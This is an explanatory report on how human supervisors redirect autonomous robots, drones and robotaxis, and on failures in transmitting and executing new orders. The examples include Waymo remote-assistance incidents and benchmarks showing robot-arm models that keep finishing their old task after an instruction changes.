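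These reports support the claim that staff could not quickly bring a thrashing robot under control. They do not establish that losing communication with its supervisor set the robot off, or that it lacked an emergency stop. Cutting its power would have been much less risky when it was on its back than when it was standing, because it had little further to fall. It is unclear why nobody managed to cut the power immediately.

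### Orders that come too early

A supervisor can also do harm by acting promptly. The clearest case is a swarm, a large group of robots that move by simple rules and respond to their neighbours. An order given before the swarm has settled can produce a worse result than one given later. Walker and colleagues (2012) and Nagavalli and colleagues (2014) call this effect neglect benevolence.

A small invented model shows how this can happen. Twenty robots stand in a ring with a radius of 2 metres, and their supervisor has ordered them to spread out to 12 metres. Each robot's speed, in metres per second, is one tenth of its remaining distance to the target in metres. After *t* seconds the radius is therefore

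*r* = 12 − 10*e*^(−*t*/10)

The supervisor now wants a ring of 10 metres instead. If she sends the new order at the very start, the robots need 44 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If she waits 16 seconds, they have already reached it under the old order, and the new one only has to keep them there. If she waits 30 seconds, they have gone out to 11.5 metres and have to come back, so the whole change takes 57 seconds.

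The early order loses time because the robots move faster when the target is further away, and switching from the old, more distant target makes them slow down sooner. But if the supervisor wanted a ring of 1 metre, the robots would be moving away from it the whole time, so she should send the order at once.

Early orders can also split a swarm whose robots copy their neighbours' direction. While the robots are still gathering, some may be out of range of the rest, and an order to turn that reaches only the nearer group sends it off without the others. A supervisor who waits until the robots have gathered can turn the whole swarm.

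A supervisor would find it hard to judge by eye when to send an order to a swarm. Software programmed with the robots' rules could calculate when the swarm would finish if she sent the order now, in ten seconds or in thirty, and show her the results. But an order that protects someone from injury should go out immediately.

Acting too soon can waste effort with a single robot as well. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. In each, the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could intervene once by setting a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnels it explored.

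The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, and their robots covered no more ground than a robot left alone, as far as the data could show. The 11 people with moderate experience and the five experts did better than the robot alone. But after intervening, one expert thought the robot might have corrected itself if given more time. In one of the four scenarios, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. It had driven well for most of that run and made a poor choice only near the end.

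Jiang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of timing from that of skill, because novices also placed their waypoints less well, in one scenario sending the robot into a narrow tunnel that experts avoided. The researchers also seem to have analyzed each participant's four runs as if four different people had made them, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. It is still worrying that novices were about as confident as experts, averaging 7.0 out of 10 to the experts' 6.8 among the 19 participants who rated their confidence. A supervisor's own certainty is therefore a poor guide to whether she should step in.

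### When intervention helps

The best evidence for intervention comes from real robots. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran twelve 30-minute search missions at a test site in Brisbane. Teams of three or four robots, some on tracks and some on four legs, looked for objects such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin. An operator could redirect or steer the robots in half the missions, but could only confirm what they found in the other half.

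Teams with an active operator found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 for the robots alone, and covered about 11 percent more ground. In one pair of missions, a new obstacle left a gap so narrow that the autonomous team got stuck, while the operator guided his team past it. Operators also noticed unexplored branches and sent robots there before time ran out.

For 70 percent of the mission time, operators used a mode that let them assign tasks or mark areas as urgent while the robots drove themselves. They steered by hand for an average of about two minutes per mission.

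Robinson and colleagues tested only two operators, each with about 100 previous runs, so the results provide little evidence about beginners. The operator always ran his own mission first and then watched the autonomous one on the same course. Having seen the course may have helped him confirm the robots' finds more quickly, which would make the benefit of intervention look smaller. But in the autonomous missions he was not allowed to correct an object's label or position, which would make the benefit look larger. One operator said such a correction had earned him at least one point in his first mission. Some of the nine extra objects may therefore have come from reading the images better rather than directing the robots better.

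The safety results are too sparse to support a conclusion. There were two safety-related emergency stops with an active operator and three without. Robinson and colleagues present this as a 34 percent lower rate, but one more fall would have removed the difference.

Directing the robots also took attention away from their reports. Operators took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a new detection when they could direct the robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch. In the last pair of missions, the autonomous team found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the directed one. By then one operator had concluded that he should leave the robots alone unless they were doing something plainly wrong.

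One operator recalled an earlier run in a cave in which he and a colleague had lost confidence in the robots and taken manual control, which caused the robots to roll over and break. Another admitted that he had intervened more on one day partly because he was in a bad mood.

Conflicting information can also lead people to take over. In Andersson and Othman's experiment, people took over in 31.8 percent of cases when the drone's pictures conflicted with the vehicle's own, and in 7.6 percent when they matched. The drone had flown ahead, so its pictures could be out of date by the time the vehicle arrived. The figures measure how readily people took over, not whether the vehicle needed help. A time stamp on the drone's pictures might prevent some unnecessary takeovers.

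Intervention seems most useful when the supervisor has information the robot lacks, such as that a side tunnel is still unexplored, and can pass it on without steering the robot. The case for taking the controls is much weaker, especially for someone who has little practice or has several other machines to watch. The following table applies this to the five responses, with the most urgent situation first. It synthesizes the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a procedure.

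| Situation | Response | What to check first | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is endangering someone | Stop it by the method chosen for that machine | Nothing | |
| The supervisor cannot tell why it changed course | Hold it | It can stay there safely, and for how long | Let it continue to a place where it can wait |
| It has a good reason and a safe route | Let it continue | She can still intervene later | Hold it while she checks the route |
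| It is stuck, and a waypoint has not helped | Take manual control | The link is fast enough, and the other machines can do without her | Hold it and send someone |
| Another task is more urgent | Hold it, then reassign it | Its charge, its load and the unfinished work | Send another machine |
| A swarm is still changing formation | Wait, then reassign it | A later order would finish sooner | Send the order now |

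## Getting the new order across without error

Suppose the supervisor at the waterworks has held her robot, checked its charge and gripper, and decided to send it to the valve house after all. She wants it to charge just long enough for the trip, then go to the east valve house and look for a leak, while another robot finishes pumps 10 to 14. The robot may store only "valve house" from this plan.

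Her order passes through five stages on the way, and each has its typical error.

| Stage | What happens | Typical error | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | She puts her intention into words, or answers a question | She leaves out something she takes for granted | She does not say which valve house |
| Interface | A button, menu or lever turns her choice into a message | The control does something different in the current mode | "Send" queues the trip instead of starting it |
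| Channel | The message waits its turn and travels | It arrives late or never | The robot is already in the lift |
| Interpretation | Software works out what to do | It reads more into the message than she meant | It deletes the unfinished inspection |
| Memory | The robot keeps the order until something ends it | It drops the order too soon or keeps it too long | It sets off at night, after a plumber has fixed the leak |

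A message such as "order received" confirms only that the channel worked. The robot could send it despite an error at any other stage.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

One such error, in Austin, Texas, began when a driverless taxi sent a question. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The taxi, run by the Alphabet subsidiary Waymo, encountered a school bus that had stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, on a five-lane road with no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop.

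The Waymo, with nobody inside, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it warns that the preliminary information may change.

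The account does not establish what the agent could see. It relies on video and notes that the bus had its own cameras, but footage from the bus cannot show what the agent in Michigan received. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, or an image taken between two flashes of its lights. Delay is a less likely explanation, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for US operations, and the bus stood there long enough for four other vehicles to pass. The agent's location also explains little. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes Senator Edward Markey's criticism of Waymo for using agents abroad and for the share of its agents who hold no US driving licence, but this agent was in the US.

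The prompt "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was some other kind of bus, that its lights were off, or that the agent could not make out any lights. A car may drive on if the lights are off, but it should wait if the agent merely can't see them. The prompt also left out what the car would do with the answer. Adding "the car will pass this bus if you answer no" would make clear that the agent was deciding whether to send a car past children, not just describing a picture.

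Waymo says that its agents respond to specific requests, do not monitor vehicles continuously, and give advice that the car can use or reject. But if a car has stopped because its data are uncertain, advice that resolves the uncertainty works as permission to proceed. The car is waiting for approval, as at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, and the agent may have given it without realising. The car's ability to reject advice is weak protection here, because it asks for help when its own evidence is already uncertain.

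Designers could give the two answers unequal weight, because a mistaken "No" could kill a child, while a mistaken "Yes" would cause only a short wait. The car would stay where it is after a "Yes" and move after a "No" only if its own cameras had also detected no red lights for several seconds.

The agent's answer may not have been the whole cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier software defect that let Waymos set off again before a school bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to correct this, but violations continued. The NTSB reports that the car moved after the agent answered "No", but not how its software used the answer. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, says that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question,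 whereas the NTSB gives only the sequence of events. It is also impossible to say how rare such an answer is, because none of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often their agents intervene.

### One lever with two functions

An interface can produce an order that nobody meant to give. On 25 April 2006, a pilot in Arizona unintentionally shut off the fuel to the Predator B he was flying, a large drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection, by moving from one control console to another. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes the two consoles as nearly identical. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the drone's camera from the other. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft.

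| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

That night the pilot's console froze, so he moved to the camera console and transferred control to it. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and the camera console's levers to be matched to those on the old console before the transfer. He later said he had been in a hurry and had not used it. When he transferred control, the lever in front of him was still in the middle position, which had locked the camera's iris but now shut off the fuel.

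The transfer took place at 03:32:57. An engine warning appeared four seconds later, and at 03:35:03 the control room lost all data from the drone. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong. He saw the drone losing height but didn't know why. The display ahead of him showed no engine data, and the warning was one of many on a lower screen. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, so a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped.

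The pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too. The crew switched off the ground transmitter so that the drone would follow its programmed route for a lost link, meaning a loss of communication between a machine and its supervisor. Without engine power, the drone could not hold its height on that route. It glided into the desert within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. The design seems to deserve more blame than that wording suggests. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone stopped after its crew switched operating positions, though they restarted it. The pilot at Nogales had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training records listed no specific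 practice in switching consoles.

The NTSB asked Customs and Border Protection to have the manufacturer make such accidental shutdowns impossible. One proposed change would block a transfer while the levers are in different positions, but by October 2007 the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it.

Any lever, slider or switch that stays where someone left it can cause this problem, because its position becomes an order as soon as the console takes control. If the waterworks supervisor hands her robot to a colleague whose speed slider is at maximum, the robot may speed up before he touches anything. Designers could also make the robot keep its current speed until he moves the slider.

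### More questions than people can answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

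The city held a hearing the following March. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages and says just over 800 Waymos entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, says each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stoppages for cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

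City staff could not get their requests through to Waymo either. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This may be enough on an ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times, but a blackout puts hundreds of them in the same trouble at once.

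An invented example shows how quickly a queue can build up. Ten agents who each need 30 seconds per request can clear 1,200 requests an hour. If 3,000 an hour come in, the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. A car that asks for help *t* hours after the surge begins will wait

*W* = 1,800*t* / 1,200 = 1.5*t* hours

so a car that asks after 20 minutes waits half an hour. If the surge ends after one hour and requests fall to 600 an hour, the agents need another three hours to clear the backlog.

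The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate, but a stopped car sends no new requests because it doesn't reach the next dark junction. Suppose that 800 cars produce the 3,000 requests, so that each car sends one for every 16 minutes it drives. The agents answer 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 40 minutes on average. It drives for 16 of those minutes and waits for 24. The queue levels off at about 480 cars because, with most of the fleet stopped in the street, new requests arrive only as fast as the agents answer them.

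Doubling the number of agents would not be enough in this example, because it takes 25 just to keep pace. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The backup agents would have to start within minutes to prevent a long queue.

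Waymo's main technical remedy has been to give its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests. In the example, ten agents could just keep up if this cut requests by 60 percent. The change also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. That seems reasonable for a dark traffic light, where the car can follow a simple rule, but it would be a poor way to reduce requests about school buses.

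Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that answering requests in a poor order can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents would by itself. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who answered the oldest request first might release a car that was still stuck behind another waiting for an answer. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a system for prioritizing requests.

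Overload may not have been the only problem. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Smith raises both possibilities and a third, that the cars were rejecting the advice they received. Extra agents would help only with the backlog.

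### How long an order stays in force

On 8 May 2026, another Waymo stopped when signalled by one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at a junction, but it moved off too soon. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which relays the company's recall filing, passing traffic briefly hid the officer after the car stopped. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

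AutoSpies, a car news site, is a weak source for the finer details, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, also says the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, after finishing the software update on 6 November. It filed another recall the same day over closed freeway lanes, a problem that had already led California to ban its cars from freeways.

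Neither report explains how the software handled the officer's signal. It may have treated the order as valid only while the officer was in view, in which case it needed to retain the order for longer. Or it may have remembered the order but let the clear junction override it, in which case the order needed a higher priority.

An officer's raised hand means "wait until I wave you on", so the order should end when an officer waves the car on, or when there is good evidence that the officers have left and the normal traffic rules apply again. Losing sight of the officer isn't enough evidence, but an officer may also drive away without giving another signal. After perhaps 30 seconds without seeing the officer, the car should ask a remote agent whether anyone is still directing traffic, and stay where it is until it has an answer.

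An order that restricts a machine should last until someone lifts it, and a permission should lapse if the machine does not use it soon. Some machines can't obey a restriction indefinitely, so an order to hover, for example, should come with an instruction to land.

The lifetime of a permission depends on how fast the situation can change. Suppose a remote agent looks at a picture of a junction and tells the car that it may cross. The nearest approaching vehicle is at distance *d* and travelling at speed *v*, and the car needs time *c* to clear the junction. The car has to start within

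*T* = *d*/*v* − *c*

after the camera takes the picture. If the vehicle is 100 metres away at 15 metres per second and the car needs 4 seconds to cross, *T* is about 2.7 seconds. At Waymo's median delay, sending the picture and returning the answer would take about 0.3 seconds, assuming that the delay is the same in both directions. That leaves the agent 2.4 seconds. Andersson and Othman's participants took longer than this on average to decide whether to take over, and although theirs was a different task, it suggests that many answers would come too late.

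The age of a permission has to be counted from when the camera takes the picture, because the agent's answer is about the world at that moment. Counting from when the agent presses the button makes the permission look more recent than it is. A letter from Senator Markey's office similarly warns that video delays can make guidance unsafe by the time it arrives, and notes that the United States sets no minimum standard for such delays. The letter cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds was enough to worsen driving. For an agent who answers questions, thinking time will usually matter more than video delay.

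Remote agents are therefore better suited to checking facts that change slowly, such as whether a road is closed. The car itself should check for traffic just before it moves.

Travel orders need an expiry time as well. At the waterworks, the order "go to the valve house" may wait in the queue for hours while the robot's battery charges. If the supervisor adds "cancel if not started by 15:00", the robot will not set off in the evening to look for a leak that someone has already repaired.

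### What the safeguards cost in time

Each safeguard below would catch some of these errors and miss others. The times are rough assumptions, because none of the investigations measured them.

| Safeguard | Extra time | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back, in which the machine repeats the order and the sender confirms it | About 5 seconds | An order that the machine has understood but that is wrong |
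| Showing the predicted effect | About 3 seconds to read | An effect that the software fails to predict |
| Time stamp and expiry | None at first, but the sender must repeat a lapsed order | An order that is wrong from the start |
| Sender authentication | Less than a second for someone already logged in | A mistake by an authorised person |
| Matching control settings before a handover | Less than a second for software, perhaps 30 for a person with a checklist | Settings that match but are both wrong |
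| Second opinion | About 30 seconds of another person's time | A mistake that both people make |

A read-back of the words alone would have helped little in Austin, because the agent would probably have confirmed "You answered No" without thinking. "Passing the school bus now. Confirm?" would have been more likely to expose a misunderstanding, because it adds the predicted effect to the read-back. It still would not have helped an agent who was sure that the lights were off.

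The waterworks supervisor might receive the reply "Charging until 13:40, then east valve house, arriving 13:55. Pumps 10 to 14 not assigned." She can then see that the robot will not leave at once and that she has forgotten to give the remaining pumps to another robot.

A five-second read-back matters little for one order, but the delays add up in a queue. With a read-back on every request, the ten agents in the earlier example would clear about 1,030 an hour instead of 1,200. Routine questions could do without one, particularly if a wrong answer would only make the car wait longer. The machine should carry out an emergency stop first and confirm it afterwards.

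Of the safeguards in the table, expiry probably gives the most protection for the effort, provided that designers decide what happens when an order lapses. When a permission lapses, the car should wait. If the car started moving again when a stop order expired, the safeguard would reproduce the May collision.

Software can easily authenticate orders that arrive through a console, because it can check who has logged in and what that person may do. A hand signal comes with no login to check. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what should happen if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. One answer is to let almost anyone stop a car but require better evidence from a person who tells it to go. Pranksters could then hold up traffic, and a car that refers a doubtful signal to a remote agent would wait at least 30 seconds, or much longer on a night like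 the one in San Francisco.

At Nogales, the pilot could have matched the levers with little delay or risk. The drone's autopilot was set to hold altitude, speed and heading, so it would probably have flown on steadily during the half-minute checklist. An automatic check would be safer still, because it works even when the pilot is in a hurry. It should show which lever does not match, and it needs an override in case the old console has failed and its settings are unknown.

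A second opinion takes more of the agents' time than any other safeguard. If two agents had to answer every request, the ten in the example would clear only 600 an hour. It makes more sense to require a second opinion only for permissions whose consequences nobody can undo, such as passing a school bus or releasing a suspended load. If these make up one request in 20, the average request takes 31.5 seconds of agents' time and the ten can still clear about 1,140 an hour.

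If each agent wrongly gives permission once in 100 cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in the same case once in 10,000. In practice their mistakes will not be independent, since both may be looking at the same blurred picture. The second agent should therefore have a different camera view where possible and answer before seeing the first agent's choice. If they disagree, the car stays where it is.

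## Checking that the machine drops the old task

The waterworks robot has charged, driven to the east valve house and stopped in front of a tool shelf. The supervisor tells it to pick up a lamp. While its arm is reaching for it, she decides a listening rod would find the leak faster and changes the order. Her screen shows "picking up listening rod", but the arm carries on and lifts the lamp.

A read-back cannot reveal this error, because the robot has stored the right words. Several research groups have found the same failure in robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. The supervisor can detect it only by watching what the arm does to both the new target and the old one.

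### How a changed instruction reaches the arm

A vision-language-action model usually outputs a short series of movements at a time. If the instruction changes partway through a series, the remaining movements belong to the old task. The obvious precaution is to discard them and compute new ones from the new instruction and the latest camera images.

*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* took this precaution, and *DeRail* also cleared the models' memory of earlier images. Most task switches still failed in both, because the new movements start from the physical state that the old task produced, for example with the hand already beside the lamp and its fingers open.

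In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) blame the training data. Researchers usually record demonstrations one task at a time, so a hand close to a lamp in the recordings nearly always goes on to grasp it. The model can then predict the next movement from the picture, and training does little to teach it to use the instruction.

An experiment in *DeRail* supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the camera images with a constant average image, success fell almost to zero. When they kept the images but changed the instruction to "remain still", the models often still completed the task. In one model, π0.5, the difference between instructions persisted throughout the part of the network that processes language but was much weaker in the part that generates movements.

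Chen and colleagues measure how much an instruction matters in a given situation by

*I* = *H*(movement) − *H*(movement | instruction)

where *H* is the uncertainty about the next movement, in bits. Suppose the two possible instructions, lamp and rod, are equally likely. If the arm always goes left for the lamp and right for the rod, someone who doesn't know the instruction faces 1 bit of uncertainty and someone who does faces none, so *I* is 1. If the arm goes left in both cases, *I* is 0 and the order has no effect. Across several models and training methods, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with success at switching. A high value means only that the order alters the movement, and the robot may still fail at the new task.

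### Forty changes of task

DTU-Bench tested 13 configurations of published models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The researchers wrote 40 task changes of seven types and ran each from 50 starting arrangements. A change could come early, in the middle or late, which in a pick-and-place task meant while the arm was approaching the object, grasping or lifting it, or carrying it. The robot then had 300 more actions, and the simulator checked whether the new goal was met at the end.

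On the tasks where the target object changed, the models averaged 95.8 percent success at the original task and 1.6 percent at the new one. One model, DM0.5, reached 13.5 percent on the new task, while the other 12 configurations averaged less than 1 percent.

The table below gives the lowest and highest success rates among the 13 configurations, with simplified examples.

| What changed | Example | Original task | New task |
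|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The same bowl, but onto the stove | 60.0–98.0% | 36.4–68.8% |
| Several requirements at once | Another object and another place | 67.2–92.8% | 0.9–19.5% |
| Target object | Cream cheese, not soup | 79.0–99.8% | 0–13.5% |
| Required final state | Leave the drawer open, not closed | 30.7–90.7% | 0–5.6% |
| Position relative to another object | Left of the plate, not right | 24.2–89.9% | 0–1.8% |
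| One part of a longer job | Soup as the second item, not butter | 44.5–98.0% | 0–1.7% |
| Description of the target | The bowl by the plate, not the one on the stove | 69.6–98.4% | 0–1.2% |

The two columns of results cover different tasks, so some of the gap may come from the new tasks being harder. To check this, the researchers also gave the models each new instruction from the start. When the instruction changed several requirements at once, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, did 96.7 percentage points worse when it received the instruction midway than when it had it from the start.

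They also compared changing the destination with changing the object in a single scene, using the models π0 and π0.5. Both succeeded in all ten runs with a new destination, even when the arm was already holding the object. Once the arm had a firm grasp, neither succeeded in any of five runs with a new object, though both could do that task when they began with it.

In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) tested ten models under simulated disturbances that were either present when an instruction began or introduced while the robot was moving. Disturbances that altered only what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, reduced performance by 5.4 percentage points less when they arrived mid-movement. This advantage disappeared when the robot returned to where it had begun the instruction, which suggests that it came from progress already made. That progress remained useful because the instruction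 stayed the same in these tests, but it hinders the robot when the target object changes.

Later changes did not always do more harm in DTU-Bench. DM0.5's success rate with new destinations fell from 64.4 percent for early changes to 48.8 percent for late ones, but most models' success rates with new objects were close to zero at every stage.

When DM0.5 succeeded with a new object, it finished the old task first in 184 of 192 cases. Three other models did the same in 90 to 95 percent of their successes, although two of them had only 10 and 19 successes. In one task, the researchers changed the object to put away from soup to cream cheese. DM0.5 had put the cheese away in 4 of 15 runs after 300 actions and in all 15 after 600, but it always put the soup away first.

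The 300-action limit therefore understates how well the models can do the new task, but a longer limit would make them look more obedient than they are. The robot's detour via the lamp only wastes a minute if the supervisor merely prefers the rod, but if she changed the order because the lamp has a damaged cable, the new order has already failed when the robot touches the lamp.

### Goals met by accident

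In some runs, the robot met the new goal without responding to the new order. Suppose a robot is closing a drawer when it receives an instruction to leave the drawer open. The drawer is still open, so the robot meets the new goal for a while even if it keeps closing it. In such tasks, DM0.5 met the new goal for ten observations in a row in 64.9 percent of trials but still met it at the end in only 0.22 percent.

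To test whether the new instruction caused a success or the robot would have reached the new goal anyway, the researchers restored the same moment of a run twice and continued once with the old instruction and once with the new. They ran 94 such pairs with π0.5 and DM0.5. The new goal held for ten observations in 40 of the runs with the new instruction, but in 37 of those pairs it also held with the old one, so only three successes depended on the new instruction. By the end, the goal still held in five runs with the new instruction and in none with the old.

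The researchers tested the effect of the arm's posture in a further 160 runs, varying the instruction, the posture and the positions of two objects. With the arm where the old task had left it, each model first touched the nearer object in all 40 of its runs. This matched the instruction in 20 of them, the result expected if the instruction had no effect. When the researchers moved the arm to a neutral posture and left the objects where they were, DM0.5 touched the right object first in all 40 runs and π0.5 in 29. DM0.5 had therefore been able to understand the instruction in the earlier runs too. In the 20 neutral-posture runs where DM0.5 had the new instruction, it always touched the new target first but achieved the goal in only 18.

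### Moving the arm out of the way

The posture results suggest a simple remedy, which is to back the arm away before the model starts the new task. The researchers tried this on reassignments that changed the object, using a short script that moved the arm to its usual starting posture. In some runs, the script opened the gripper first.

| When the order changed | What the script did | π0.5 | DM0.5 |
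|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grasp | Nothing | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Before the grasp | Moved the arm back | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| After the grasp | Nothing | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| After the grasp | Moved the arm back | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| After the grasp | Opened the gripper, then moved the arm back | 19 of 50 | 24 of 50 |

This is a large improvement for such a crude script, and it required no retraining. But when the script opened the gripper, the object fell in 49 of 50 trials with each model. The script did not use the object's position or check what was underneath the object. The fall does not damage a simulated tin of soup, but it would break a glass bottle holding a water sample.

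The script also reduced success when only the destination changed. With π0.5, success fell from 19 of 25 trials to 16, because opening the gripper and backing away made the robot release an object it still needed and pick it up again. Software that uses this script should therefore first check whether the new task needs the object in the gripper. If it doesn't, the robot should lower the object onto a surface before letting go.

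*Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) proposes a more selective method, which moves the arm to a position from which the robot has successfully approached the new object before, then returns control to the unchanged model. The "black hole" is the unfinished task's continuing influence on the robot, which may complete the old task, stall, or switch to the new one with jerky movements. The last outcome could easily be mistaken for a successful reassignment, but jerky movements are unwelcome when the arm is holding something or working near people.

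The remedy in *DeRail* leaves the arm where it is and exaggerates the effect of the new order. The software asks the model what it would do under the new instruction and under the old one, then moves the arm by

*a* = *a*(new) + *w* × (*a*(new) − *a*(old))

For example, the new instruction might move the hand 3 centimetres towards the lamp and 1 centimetre towards the rod, while the old one would move it 4 centimetres towards the lamp and none towards the rod. Subtracting the old movement from the new gives −1 centimetre towards the lamp and +1 towards the rod. With *w* = 2, twice this difference is added to the new movement, so the hand moves 1 centimetre towards the lamp and 3 towards the rod. The full method can correct for several competing tasks at once, and *w* grows as the hand gets closer to the usual path of a competing task.

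In one simulated test with π0.5, this raised success from 5.8 to 54.6 percent when the instruction changed after 15 to 21 steps, but only from 0.8 to 14.2 percent when it changed after 21 to 27 steps. It cannot help if the old and new instructions produce the same movement, because there is then no difference to exaggerate. The full method also needs recordings of every task that might interfere, which are easier to collect in a laboratory than at a waterworks.

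### Training a robot to switch

Chen and colleagues try to correct the training data itself. On LIBERO, three models that each completed over 90 percent of single tasks succeeded in only about 25, 30 and 40 percent of switches between tasks. The researchers look for moments in one task when the instruction has little influence, as measured by *I*. They find a similar stage in a recording of another task and generate a short movement that joins the two. The robot then continues with the second task, and the successful runs become training examples. After that, the robot practises switching, and the researchers train it again on its own successes.

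This raised switching success on LIBERO by about 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also ran a test without the practice stage in a real kitchen set-up with an oven, a bowl and a tea bag. Switching success was 7 percent for the original model, 33 percent after training on ordinary demonstrations, and 73 percent after training on the generated switches as well. The original model is a poor baseline because it could seldom do even the single tasks. The model trained on ordinary demonstrations is a fairer one, since it completed 90 percent of those tasks but still failed two switches in three. The size of the gain is uncertain because the individual results for five kinds of switch average 40 and 84 percent, not 33 and 73, and they do not explain the difference.

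*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needs no new demonstrations. It labels existing recordings to show when the gripper is touching an object, and trains the model to choose between three behaviours. If the instruction still matches the task, the robot carries on. If the instruction has changed and the gripper is touching something, the robot reverses its recent movements, which puts the object back. If the instruction has changed and the gripper is free, the robot moves towards the usual starting posture for the new task. The training examples for reversing are recordings played backwards.

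In simulation, SwitchVLA succeeded in 93.5 percent of task switches before contact, 50.9 percent during contact and 68.7 percent after the old task was complete, compared with 40.7, 8.3 and 10.2 percent for π0. On two real workstations, with four tasks each, SwitchVLA succeeded in 95.1 and 96.5 percent of switches during contact, and π0 succeeded in none.

The zero is partly due to how Li and colleagues defined success. They counted a switch as successful only if the robot also dealt with the old task in the way their method prescribes, so a robot that dropped the first object and then completed the new task would fail. A supervisor would probably want this stricter standard, but π0 had not been trained to put things back.

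Playing a movement backwards can put back a box the robot has just picked up, but it can't undo pouring water or breaking a seal. The method also depends on detecting whether the gripper is touching something. The automatic contact labels in the real recordings were right 80.7 percent of the time on average, and 60.6 percent for the worst task. If the model misclassifies the gripper as empty, the robot may start the new task while still holding the old object.

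Even with this training, errors accumulate over several switches. With six tasks in a row on the real robots, SwitchVLA completed all five switches in 54.2 percent of trials.

### Interrupted web agents and resumed routes

A software agent interrupted while using a website can leave a form half filled in. For *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench from 165 web tasks to study how agents handle interruptions. The user may add a requirement, revise a mistaken one or retract one that is no longer needed. The user's message normally arrived 60 percent of the way through the run.

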